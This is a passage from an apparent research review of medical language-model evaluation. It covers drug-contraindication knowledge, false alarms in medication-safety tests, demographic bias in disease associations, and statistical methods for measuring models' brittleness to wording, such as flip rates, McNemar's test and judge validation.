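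The 14B model did much worse on contraindications than on indications, even when Wikipedia mentioned both. It correctly answered 84.2% of the mentioned indications and 40.0% of the mentioned contraindications. Its score on indications that Wikipedia doesn't mention was 42.9%, slightly higher than its score on the mentioned contraindications.

By a rough calculation, Wikipedia's omissions explain only 1.4 points of the 22.7-point gap. Wikipedia mentions 101 of the 600 indications in this test and 40 of the 600 contraindications. If it mentioned 101 contraindications too, and the model kept its accuracy of 40.0% on mentioned contraindications and 26.2% on the rest, its overall score on contraindications would rise from 27.2% to 28.6%.

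Training text could still have a larger effect, because the calculation treats one mention the same as a thousand. An article usually gives a drug's main use in its opening lines, and many other pages repeat it, whereas a warning may appear once in a long list. Counting how often each fact occurs could therefore explain more of the gap. The 40.0% figure is also based on only 40 facts. The broad definition of a contraindication and the wording of the questions probably explain some of the gap too.

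### Larger models

No one appears to have repeated this comparison of benefits and dangers on a leading model. Studies of larger models in 2026 instead test whether the models can apply safety rules to patients, and the results look far from random.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 467 questions based on published safety rules, such as the Beers Criteria, which lists medicines that may be unsuitable for older people. An answer counted only if it included every right option and no wrong one. On ordinary cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.7%, GPT-5 83.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 74.6%. The safety rules are probably much better known than most of PrimeKG's contraindications.

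The researchers also wrote pairs of cases in which one change to the patient's details makes a rule apply or stop applying.

| Model | Right when the warning applies | Right when it no longer applies | Both cases in a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.4% | 42.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
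| Average of all 28 | 57.7% | 37.1% | 20.0% |

Most models were better at giving a warning when it applied than at dropping it when it didn't. One rule calls for a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol in older adults whose kidney function is below 30 millilitres per minute. For a patient whose kidney function was 52, the medical model Lingshu-32B correctly concluded that no listed drug needed a lower dose, but still chose tramadol. Models mentioned the changed detail in 85.6% of the answers where they wrongly kept a warning, so they had learned the danger without learning when it no longer applied.

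Models also raised many false alarms when judging whole prescriptions. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave open models a patient's details and a prescription for one of 87 common drugs. Llama-3.3-70B caught 88.1% of the unsafe prescriptions but also rejected 33.4% of the safe ones. About half of the safe cases were designed to look risky, so the false-alarm rate would probably be lower in ordinary practice.

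GPT-5 was even more prone to false alarms about drug interactions. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to list only the serious interactions among the medicines of 101 intensive-care patients. It gave 726 warnings. UpToDate, a reference tool that hospitals use, rated 80 of these interactions as serious and listed no interaction for 349. Some of the 349 may be combinations that the researchers chose not to count, such as several blood-pressure drugs that doctors had deliberately prescribed together. GPT-5 also missed 25 interactions for which UpToDate advises considering a change of treatment.

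Large models do best on questions about well-known dangers. Hou and colleagues found an average accuracy of 84.5% on paired questions about pregnancy. *The Role of Large Language Models in Hormonal Contraception Consultation* reports that three systems, including ChatGPT and Gemini, correctly identified the main contraindications in every case in a small invented set.

Large models lack many of the finer details on drug labels. Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *FDARxBench*, wrote questions from 700 FDA labels with advice from the agency's reviewers. On questions that need only one section of a label, Claude Opus scored 36.9% from memory and GPT-5.1 scored 34.3%. With the right passage in the prompt, they scored 79.4% and 81.0%. With the whole label, which contains the same passage, they scored 56.2% and 54.6%, and models generally did worse on longer labels. Xiong and colleagues did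 not compare benefits with dangers, so their results do not show whether the missing facts are mainly about safety.

Doctors don't remember all of these details either. The Decoder reports results on RxQA, a set of 600 questions about medicines drawn from two countries' official drug directories. Primary care doctors scored 48.3% from memory and 61.3% with reference books, while GPT-5.4 with web search scored 72.7%.

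More facts would not correct most of the errors that one system made with real patients. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) classifies 178 failures by a system that reviewed patients' medicines in Britain's health service. Only 14% involved wrong facts or misapplied guidelines. In the other 86%, the system misjudged the situation, for example by recommending a change too confidently or following a standard protocol that didn't suit the patient.

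## Do models absorb skewed links between diseases and groups of people?

Language models link some diseases to particular groups far more strongly than the real figures justify. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, asked the open model OLMo-7B-Instruct to describe patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. In its descriptions, 98% of the patients were women, compared with about 64% of real American patients. It is less clear whether such links change the care that current models recommend. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models and found no difference by race or sex that was consistent across the whole study. Other studies have found differences by income, housing and sexuality.

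### Three rankings of the same groups

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for this research. For each disease, it ranks groups of people in three ways: how often they are mentioned near the disease in a training corpus, how strongly a model links them to it, and how common the disease actually is among them.

For the first ranking, the researchers searched the Pile corpus for 89 diseases and for words for six racial or ethnic groups and three genders. They counted how often a disease and a group appeared within 250 tokens of each other. Shorter distances gave the same top-ranked groups. The search did not distinguish "white" as a race from "white" in "white blood cell", because software that can do so was too slow for so much text.

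For the second, the researchers put each pair of disease and group into ten sentence templates, such as "[Disease] is more common in [group] patients". They averaged each model's scores for the ten sentences and ranked the groups by that average. The Pythia and Mamba models were trained only on the Pile, so the researchers could compare these models with the actual text they were trained on. They also tested versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen in English, Chinese, Spanish and French.

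The third ranking needs real prevalence figures. The researchers found consistent official American statistics for only 15 of the 89 diseases.

To compare two rankings they used Kendall's tau, which checks whether both put each pair of groups in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means exactly opposite ones, and 0 means no relationship. These are the rankings for diabetes:

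| Group | Cases per 10,000 people in the group | Rank by real rate | Rank by mentions in the Pile | Rank by Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 2,350 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Hispanic | 1,320 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Black | 1,310 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Asian | 1,140 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| White | 860 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The five groups make ten pairs. Llama's ranking matches the order of the real rates for only two of them (Indigenous above Hispanic, and Asian above white), so tau is (2 − 8) / 10 = −0.6. The Pile's ranking matches for one pair, so its tau is −0.8.

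### How well the rankings matched

No model came close to the real figures. Average tau ranged from −0.73 to 0.33 for Llama, Mistral, Qwen and their variants, with a median of −0.05, and was near zero for Pythia and Mamba at every size. Neither extra medical training nor the tuning that turns a model into a chatbot corrected this.

The gender scores contain less information than they seem to. The official figures cover only men and women, so each disease has a single pair to rank, and average tau depends only on how many of the 15 diseases a model ranks correctly. The best score, 0.33, corresponds to 10 correct diseases, and the worst, −0.73, to two. Men have the higher rate in nine of the 15 diseases, so a model that always ranked men above women would score 0.20, and one that always ranked women above men would score −0.20. Most of the gender scores in the paper are exactly 0.20 or −0.20.

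The models trained only on the Pile matched that text better than they matched reality, especially on gender, but their rankings by race matched it poorly. The Pile mentions white people most often for 87 of the 89 diseases, but the models often ranked Black people first. Nearly all the models ranked Hispanic people second from last, whereas Indigenous people are second from last in the Pile for 86 diseases. Agreement was no better for diseases that the Pile mentions more often.

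Chen and colleagues nevertheless write in their list of contributions that differences in the training text align with the models' scores, whatever the model's size or design. But in their results section, they call the agreement on the top-ranked race "generally poor" and report that, on gender, larger models followed the corpus less closely than smaller ones.

### Rates and shares of patients

One of the ten templates, "[Disease] patients are usually [group]", describes a group's share of all patients. This differs from prevalence, the rate of the disease within the group, because a large group can have a low rate and still make up most of the patients.

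A group's diabetes rate can be very different from its share of all people with diabetes. The table below combines the rates above with the population shares in Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), *Seeds of Stereotypes*. For example, white people are 57.8% of the population and 8.6% of them have diabetes, so white people with diabetes make up 5.0% of the population. People with diabetes from all five groups make up 9.9%, so about half of people with diabetes are white. The results are approximate because the rates are adjusted for age.

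| Group | Share of US population | Share of people with diabetes | Rank by share | Rank by rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 57.8% | 50% | 1 | 5 |
| Hispanic | 18.7% | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 12.1% | 16% | 3 | 3 |
| Asian | 5.9% | 7% | 4 | 4 |
| Indigenous | 0.7% | 2% | 5 | 1 |

The group with the lowest rate has the most patients, and the one with the highest rate has the fewest. A model that correctly ranked the groups by share of patients would score −0.4 against the ranking by rate.

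The difference between a group's disease rate and its share of patients matters less for the models than for the corpus, because eight of the ten templates concern rates in some form. (One of the other two, "[Group] patients usually have [disease]", is false of every group for diabetes.) Counts of mentions, however, naturally favour large groups. Measured against shares instead of rates, the Pile's tau for diabetes rises from −0.8 to 0.6, and Llama's from −0.6 to 0. For this disease, the corpus gives a fair picture of who the patients are, even though it looks badly skewed when compared with rates.

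The models' rankings hardly depend on the disease. In English, Llama 3 ranked Asian people first for all 89 diseases. In French it ranked Black people first for all 89, and Mistral ranked white people first for all 89. A model's score for a sentence depends partly on the probability it assigns to the word "Asian" in that position, whatever the disease, and Chen and colleagues do not describe any correction for this. Scoring the same sentences with a made-up disease would have provided a baseline to subtract. Without one, the low tau values show that these scores are a poor guide to who gets ill, but not that the models have learned a false link between any particular disease and a group.

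### Web text and invented patients

Cross-Care extended the counting method of an earlier study, *Seeds of Stereotypes*, in which Hansen and colleagues searched the RedPajama corpus for mentions of 18 diseases. Only 8% of the mentions were near a term for a racial group, while 43% were near a term for a gender. Of the mentions near a racial term, 46% referred to Black people, who are 12% of the American population, 38% to white people, who are 58%, and 8% to Hispanic people, who are 19%.

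In the Pile, by contrast, words for white people appeared near the names of almost every disease more often than words for any other racial group. The two studies used different corpora, diseases and word lists, and "black" and "white" have many uses unrelated to race. Writers also tend to leave out a patient's race when the patient is white. A count of nearby words is therefore a rough guide to what a corpus conveys about a disease, as it was for the disputed claims about vaccines and fluoride.

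Hansen and colleagues then compared the corpus with patients GPT-4 had invented for an earlier study. GPT-4 exaggerated the proportion of Black patients even more than the corpus did, particularly for hypertension, prostate cancer, HIV, lupus and sarcoidosis. For tuberculosis, it overstated the proportion of Hispanic patients, although the corpus understates it. The researchers suggest that a model may learn a strong association from a small amount of text, or form it indirectly, for example by linking a group to poverty and poverty to illness.

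*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) found a similar mismatch in hospital text. It compared an older medical model's predictions with word frequencies in a corpus, and in seven of 12 comparisons the two showed opposite patterns. For instance, "refused" was more frequent for Black patients in the corpus, but the model gave it a lower probability for them.

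Ahsan and colleagues measured the exaggeration in OLMo by having it write 1,000 short case descriptions per disease:

| Disease and group | Share of OLMo's invented patients | Share of real US patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcoidosis, women | 98% | 64% |
| Multiple sclerosis, women | 94% | 76% |
| Sarcoidosis, Black people | 69% | 38% |

In each row, the model gets the direction of the skew right but exaggerates its size. It may still have learned the correct proportions, because a model that always described the most typical patient would describe a woman in every case of a disease in which 64% of patients are women. Using such cases to teach medical students would still be harmful, because the students would almost never see a man with the disease.

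OLMo also made 74% of its hepatitis B patients Asian. Ahsan and colleagues give the true share as 21%, but they cite a report on prevalence, so that figure may be the infection rate among Asian adults rather than the share of patients who are Asian.

### Where a model represents sex and race

Ahsan and colleagues looked for these associations inside OLMo with activation patching, the technique Mo and colleagues used on drug names. They gave the model the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved its activations for the last word. They then inserted those activations as the model read the name of a disease it associated with women.

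The patch worked best at layer 18, on the last token of the disease's name. At its original strength it did not change the patient's sex, but at twice the strength it made every patient male. In the published example, the patient's medical history stayed much the same. Activations from the word "prostate" in "prostate cancer" had the same effect. When they were patched into sentences about nurses and secretaries, the model switched to male pronouns in 25 of 26 cases. OLMo therefore seems to include the patient's sex in its representation of the disease, before it has written anything about the patient.

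Race was harder to find and to change. It depended on several tokens and on both early and middle layers. The researchers had to patch several neighbouring layers at once to get a larger effect.

The researchers also tested whether the patches affected a medical judgement. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed all words that revealed the patient's sex, and asked whether the patient was at risk of depression. OLMo answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with a female patch than with a male one, and 8.3 points more often with a Black patch than with a white one. The racial difference varied considerably across four wordings of the question, and it fell to 4.3 points when the researchers stated the patient's race instead of using a patch.

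A model's written explanation may not reveal these skewed links. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) describes a pattern of activity in Google's Gemma 2 models that responds to "African American" and also to "incarceration". Strengthening this pattern made the models write about Black patients and could bring up damaging associations. The models' written reasoning did not mention race as a factor. Models also rarely mentioned the affix in a drug's name when they had relied on it to identify the drug.

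### Changing the training text

Most of this evidence compares an already trained model with a corpus. In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) instead varied the training corpus. They trained three small model designs on each of three corpora, using 89 billion tokens per model. One corpus was HC4, which they had assembled mainly from medical and scientific papers. The other two, SlimPajama and FineWeb, were general collections.

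The researchers then took MedQA cases involving pain and made versions that stated the patient's ethnicity, gender or age, plus a neutral version. For each group they counted the pain medicines that became significantly more probable than in the neutral version, and subtracted the number that became less probable.

The training corpus clearly affected the results. Models trained on HC4 tended to raise the probability of pain medicines for Asian and Black patients. Models trained on the general corpora tended to lower the probability of opioids for Asian, Black and white patients, which looks more like an effect of mentioning any ethnicity than a bias toward one group. For elderly patients, HC4 models made opioids less probable and the general models made pain relief more probable.

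Maslenkova and colleagues call these shifts over- and underprescription, but the score doesn't measure how large a shift is or indicate which prescription would have been right. If six opioids became more probable and two less, the score would be 4 whether the probabilities had changed by 1% or 50%. Doctors also normally prescribe opioids sparingly to elderly patients as a precaution. Models of different designs gave different results even when trained on the same corpus, and with only one model per combination of design and corpus, some of the variation may come from chance in training. All nine models had fewer than 180 million parameters, far too few for useful medical advice.

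### When a patient's group should change the answer

Weighing a diagnosis differently for different groups is sometimes medically justified. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans, so a doctor should give it somewhat more weight when a Black patient has matching symptoms, though how much more is in question.

About 37.6% of American adults with the disease are Black, compared with 12.05% of the population. A Black person is therefore about 4.4 times as likely as anyone else to have it:

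(0.376 / 0.1205) / (0.624 / 0.8795) = 4.4

If 69% of patients were Black, as in OLMo's invented cases, the ratio would be 16. A model that used that figure would overestimate the likelihood of sarcoidosis in Black patients and miss cases in other patients.

The depression result is harder to judge. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so a model that rates women's risk slightly higher may be using real information. But diagnosis rates also depend on how readily doctors recognise an illness in different people, so a model that copies those rates will also copy any bias in them.

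Pain from a broken leg is a simpler case, because the patient's race is no reason to treat it differently. Young and Matthews cite extensive evidence that American doctors still give Black patients less pain relief than white patients.

Researchers can separate medically defensible differences from biased ones before they run a test. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, list in advance which differences would be medically defensible for each decision and exclude those from any claim of bias. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) uses cases that clinicians wrote so that the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis.

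### Treatment advice from recent models

The largest study of advice gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. It presented each case with 32 patient backgrounds and kept the medical details the same. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. They recommended mental health assessments several times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, and advanced scans more often for people with high incomes. Neither guidelines nor clinical reasoning supported these differences.

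Omar and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5, using 500 cases. They found no improvement over GPT-4o, and GPT-5 seemed worse on several measures.

Young and Matthews got a different result for pain. They used six cases of their own and 50 that a clinician had written for an earlier test. Each patient was Black, white, Hispanic or Asian and male or female, and the case either stated this or implied it through a name. They tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, some in several configurations.

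None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man was significant after correction for the number of tests. Six were significant under a less strict correction within a single configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek with reasoning switched on offered opioids to Black patients about 10 percentage points more often. On the clinician's cases, the models' pain ratings differed between groups by at most about a quarter of a point out of 10.

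The results for opioids are less conclusive, since Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of up to 16 points in some configurations. Many models also offered an opioid to nearly every patient, and such easy decisions are a weak test of bias. The choice of model made a far bigger difference. The white man received the higher dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the configuration. The commercial models in the study were small and inexpensive, so the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

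The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because Young and Matthews tested only race and sex, and only for pain, while many of the differences in the emergency cases concerned housing, income or sexuality. Young and Matthews also cite an audit of emergency triage that judged models against what later happened to the patients. It found harmful changes in priority for people with a psychiatric history, a substance-use problem or no home, but not by race, language or insurance. Developers train models to be careful about race, and may have paid less attention to these other labels. Young and Matthews considered whether that training might only hide a bias that would appear when a patient was given a name, but they found none when they used names.

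*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, reports that answers from one of them, Qwen, suggested women needed less pain medication than men.

The first independent test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, also found no clear effect of race or gender on how urgently the service told people to seek care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the test. According to the abstract, which MedicalBrief reprints, the data could not rule out differences large enough to matter.

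Some high figures for bias are mostly due to other causes. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" before 150 MedQA questions, and six models changed 20.3% of their answers. But that figure includes changes after phrases about white patients, and their program added phrases even to questions about newborns or medical statistics. Some of the changes are probably ordinary variation between runs, which affected 8.7% of decisions in one system that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested. In the 2025 study of patient messages, swapping the patient's gender changed the advice only slightly more often than typing errors did.

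Attempts to make models fairer can introduce new assumptions about patients. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) added one sentence to medical questions, asking models to pay attention to diversity and inclusion. The questions gave no demographic details, but all 47 models sometimes added some, such as a race, an age or poor access to care. Most of these additions were harmless, but some changed which option the model recommended.

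## How should brittleness be measured?

A test of brittleness should give one model matched versions of the same questions, repeat the unchanged version to measure random variation, and report the accuracy drop, the flip rate and the worst result over several variants. It also needs enough questions to distinguish a small drop from chance, roughly 1,000 to 4,000 for a drop of two percentage points. When RABBITS replaced generic drug names with brand names, Llama-3-70B lost 40 correct answers on the 348 MedMCQA questions, far more than chance would produce. GPT-4o lost 7 on the 378 MedQA questions, which could be chance.

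### A procedure

These steps describe a name swap, but they work for any lexical perturbation.

1. Choose questions whose answer depends on the drug. One check is to replace the name with "a medicine". If the model still answers correctly, the question reveals little about drug names.
2. Write several variants of each question, for example with a well-known brand name and a rare one. Change nothing else, and keep the options in the same order.
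3. Ask two clinicians to answer every variant without seeing any model's answers. Remove a variant if either of them thinks that the right answer has changed or that the question no longer makes sense.
4. Test separately whether the model knows each name and the fact that the question depends on.
5. Run every version several times, including the unchanged one, and start a new conversation for each question.
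6. Compare the versions question by question. Publish which answers were right and wrong, not only the totals. This doesn't reveal the questions themselves.

### Checking that the meaning is unchanged

If a variant changes the right answer, the model should change its answer too. Software that rates the similarity of two sentences often misses these changes in meaning. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may score as very similar. The program that replaced "auscultation" with "stethoscope" in their synonym test also chose its replacements by similarity.

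Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues wrote ten variants of each of 200 medical questions. They kept a variant only if a program trained to judge logical implication found that it and the original implied each other. A language model then reviewed the variants that passed, and a clinical expert audited them. This method should catch a change from "has" to "denies", but it is less suited to brand names, because a program that wasn't trained on the name Zestril can't confirm that it means lisinopril. A drug database and a clinician are safer for checking name swaps.

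An example in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) shows why the check matters. The original question describes a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer after a paraphrase that mentions "distinct facial features". If that phrase replaced the mentions of the jaw and palate, the paraphrase removed two clues, and the changed answer isn't evidence of brittleness.

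GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases, so the researchers treat its results with caution. A language model's paraphrases may even be easier to answer than the original questions if their wording is more standard.

### Measuring random variation

A model's responses to identical requests often differ even when its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, is set to zero. Many studies use this setting and assume that answers will repeat exactly. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at temperature zero, about 24% of GPT-4o-mini's responses to identical requests were distinct, as were 9% of Llama 3.1 8B's. These figures count any difference in the text, so the share of responses that give a different answer would be lower.

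Running the unchanged questions at least twice and counting how many answers differ shows how much the answers vary without any change in wording. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that some services store a response and return it when a request is repeated, which would make this variation look like zero. Companies also update their models without notice, so it is best to run all versions of the questions in the same period and in mixed order.

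### Accuracy drop, flip rate and worst case

For *N* questions, let *A*₀ be the model's accuracy on the unchanged version and *A*₁ to *A*ₖ its accuracy on *k* variants. The main measures are:

- accuracy drop for variant *j* = *A*₀ − *A*ⱼ
- flip rate = questions whose answer differs between the unchanged version and the variant / *N*
- noise rate = questions whose answer differs between two runs of the unchanged version / *N*
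- excess flip rate = flip rate − noise rate
- largest drop = *A*₀ − the lowest of *A*₁ to *A*ₖ
- worst-case accuracy = questions answered correctly in every version / *N*

The excess flip rate estimates how many flips the wording adds. A flip rate is hard to interpret without the noise rate, which Yun and colleagues measured for their leading questions.

Accuracy drop and flip rate can rank models differently. After Zhao and Yang placed a false health claim before each question, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers, but Qwen's accuracy fell 6 points and GPT-4.1-nano's fell 8. More of Qwen's flips must have been from one wrong answer to another, or from wrong to right. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 was the most consistent model on clinical questions but the least accurate, at 33.0–43.5%.

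The two worst-case measures capture different things. Suppose a model scores 80% with generic names and 77%, 76% and 78% with three sets of brand names, and answers 68% of the questions correctly in all four versions. The largest drop is 4 points, which is how much the least favourable set of names lowers the score. Worst-case accuracy is 68%, 12 points below the original score, because the model answers 12% of the questions correctly with generic names but gets them wrong with at least one set of brand names that a patient might use.

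Both measures tend to get worse as researchers add variants, even if wording has no effect. If a model has an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly on each run, its worst-case accuracy over four runs is only 88.5% (0.97⁴). Lunardi and colleagues found that the share of questions with a single consistent answer fell with each paraphrase they added. A fair comparison therefore tests four versions of a question against four runs of the original.

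Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) separate wording from difficulty in another way in *Brittlebench*. For each question, they calculate *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of versions the model answers correctly. A question it gets right in three of four versions scores 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19, and one it always gets right or always gets wrong scores zero. They then divide the average of these scores by the total variance, *A*(1 − *A*), where *A* is the accuracy over all versions. If accuracy is 80% and the average score is 0.04, wording accounts for 0.04 / 0.16, or 25%, of the variance.

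On general, non-medical questions, this share reached about half for some models. But Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so the figure includes random variation, and they call it an upper bound.

### Is the drop larger than chance?

McNemar's test compares two sets of answers to the same questions. It ignores questions that the model got right both times or wrong both times. Let *b* be the number that went from right to wrong and *c* the number that went from wrong to right. If the new names made no difference, each of these questions would be equally likely to fall in either group, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

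χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*),

and a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

Gallifant and colleagues published only totals, which give *b* − *c* but not *b* and *c* separately. The counts below are therefore assumptions, based on a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, the variance of the difference in their scores is usually close to *A*(1 − *A*). If this also holds for one model with two sets of names, about 64 of Llama-3-70B's answers and 33 of GPT-4o's changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

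| | Llama-3-70B, MedMCQA | GPT-4o, MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 348 | 378 |
| Right with generic names | 272 | 341 |
| Right with brand names | 232 | 334 |
| Right to wrong, *b* (assumed) | 52 | 20 |
| Wrong to right, *c* (assumed) | 12 | 13 |
| χ² | 25.0 | 1.5 |
| Probability of a difference this large by chance | under 0.0001% | 22% |
| Accuracy drop, with 95% confidence interval | 11.5 points (7.2 to 15.8) | 1.9 points (−1.1 to 4.8) |

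Llama's result doesn't depend on the assumed counts. It got 76 questions wrong with generic names, so *c* is at most 76 and *b* is at most 116. Even at those maximums, χ² would be 40² / 192 = 8.3, well above 3.84.

GPT-4o's net loss of 7 correct answers would be significant at the 5% level only if *c*, the number of answers that went from wrong to right, were 0 or 1. That is unlikely for a model that started with 37 wrong answers. This threshold comes from calculating the coin-toss probability exactly, which is better than approximating it when the counts are small.

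GPT-4o's overall drop of 2.9 points with brand names is probably real, although the MedQA part of it is too small to show an effect on its own. The model also got 14 fewer questions right on MedMCQA, for a total loss of 21 correct answers across the two sets. That loss is statistically significant unless more than about 40 of the 70 questions that the model first got wrong became right.

### How many questions are needed?

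The required number depends on the size of the drop, δ, and on the share of answers that change between right and wrong, *d*:

*N* = 7.85 × (*d* − δ²) / δ²

The factor 7.85 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% and the chance of detecting a real drop at 80%. For a drop of two points, δ is 0.02, which gives these results:

| Answers that change between right and wrong | Questions needed |
|---|---|
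| 5% | 970 |
| 10% | 1,950 |
| 20% | 3,920 |

If GPT-4o has 33 changes in 378 questions (8.7%), as assumed, the number of questions needed is about 1,700. The RABBITS team kept about 30% of the MedQA questions they screened, so finding 1,700 would mean screening about 5,700.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a common mistake in this calculation. Many calculators assume that the two scores come from different questions, and users then try to correct the result for pairing. In the paper's example, with scores of 65% and 60%, this correction gives 515 questions with three of the five tools tested, but the right number is 1,028.

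Testing many models or names also requires more questions. If a study tests 23 models at the 5% level and brand names affect none of them, about one will still appear to be affected by chance. The simplest correction is to divide 5% by 23, which nearly doubles the number of questions needed.

Questions about the same drug aren't independent either. A model that doesn't recognise Zestril may fail every question that mentions it. One solution is to bootstrap by drug, which means drawing drugs at random with replacement, keeping all the questions about each, recalculating the drop, and repeating this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval. The same method works when a study uses several brand names for each drug.

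Running a model repeatedly on each question can partly make up for having few questions. Wang estimates that, on a set of 164 programming problems, averaging over many runs reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 8 points to between 2 and 4. But averaging removes only the random variation in the answers, and can't make a small set of questions representative of medicine.

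### Choices that change the result

**Multiple choice or free text.** Models answer medical questions much less accurately when they aren't given options. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found that average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without options. It fell most for the two medical models, MedGemma 4B and 27B. *ROUNDS* (2026) reports that diagnostic accuracy fell from 76.9% to 57.0% across seven models. Options can let a model find the answer by elimination without identifying the drug, so a multiple-choice test may hide some brittleness. But neither study swapped drug names, and some exam questions make little sense without their options.

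**Base or chat model.** A base model has only learned to continue text, while a chat model has had further training to follow instructions. Gallifant and colleagues tested mainly base versions of the open models, so their result for Llama-3-70B may not hold for the chat version, which most people would use.

**Probabilities or written answers.** A researcher can score a model on the option it gives the highest probability or on the answer it writes. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from probability scoring and from software that expects answers in a fixed format. They asked general science questions with 12 differently worded sets of instructions. With probability scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answers and another language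 model marked them, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

That is a strong argument against relying on probabilities alone, but it doesn't show that wording is harmless. When people marked a sample of the written answers, the answers from all 12 versions were either all right or all wrong for only 73% of the questions, even though average accuracy hardly changed. Hua and colleagues also changed the instructions rather than the questions, so their results have little bearing on drug names.

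RABBITS tested the open models with software that normally scores multiple-choice questions by the probability a model assigns to each option, while the commercial models probably had to write their answers. Part of the difference in results between open and commercial models could therefore come from the scoring method.

A model's measured brittleness may depend on how much it reasons. In *Brittlebench*, the least favourable paraphrases lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5. But GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may be less sensitive to wording at its usual settings.

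If a test uses only one brand name per drug, the result depends on which name was chosen. Accuracy will probably drop a little with well-known names and a lot with obscure ones. Testing both kinds, and reporting how often each name appears in an open corpus, would show whether rarer names cause larger drops.

### Validating a model judge

Many studies use a language model to grade free-text answers, which creates a particular risk when drug names are swapped. If the reference answer is "lisinopril" and a model answers "Zestril", a grader that fails to match the two names will mark a right answer wrong. This will happen more often in the brand-name version of the test.

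Small errors of this kind can look like brittleness. For example, a model might be right 80% of the time with either name, while the judge wrongly rejects 2% of the right answers in the generic version and 5% in the brand version. The measured scores would then be 78.4% and 76.0%, a 2.4-point drop caused entirely by the judge's errors.

Listing every accepted name in the reference answer should prevent most of these errors. Clinicians should also mark a sample of answers from each version without seeing the judge's marks. The report should then give the judge's error rate for each version. If the judge makes no mistakes in a sample of 200, its true error rate is probably below about 1.5%.

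The judge should not be one of the models under test. Nananukul and Kejriwal used Claude Sonnet 5, which was not among their 14 models, and kept its instructions fixed. In *RAMBLA*, Bolton, Poyiadzi and colleagues (2024) chose GPT-4 as judge after comparing several methods, but GPT-4 was also one of the four models they tested.

Judges can be sensitive to wording too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models chose the better of two responses under differently worded instructions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both sets of instructions for eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini for seven. Ten questions are very few, and choosing the better response is harder than comparing an answer to a reference. Hua and colleagues got almost the same scores with judges from two different companies. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues for measuring each judge's sensitivity instead of assuming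 it is small. A researcher can do this by having the judge mark the same answers twice, with the instructions reworded the second time.

### Checking for memorized questions

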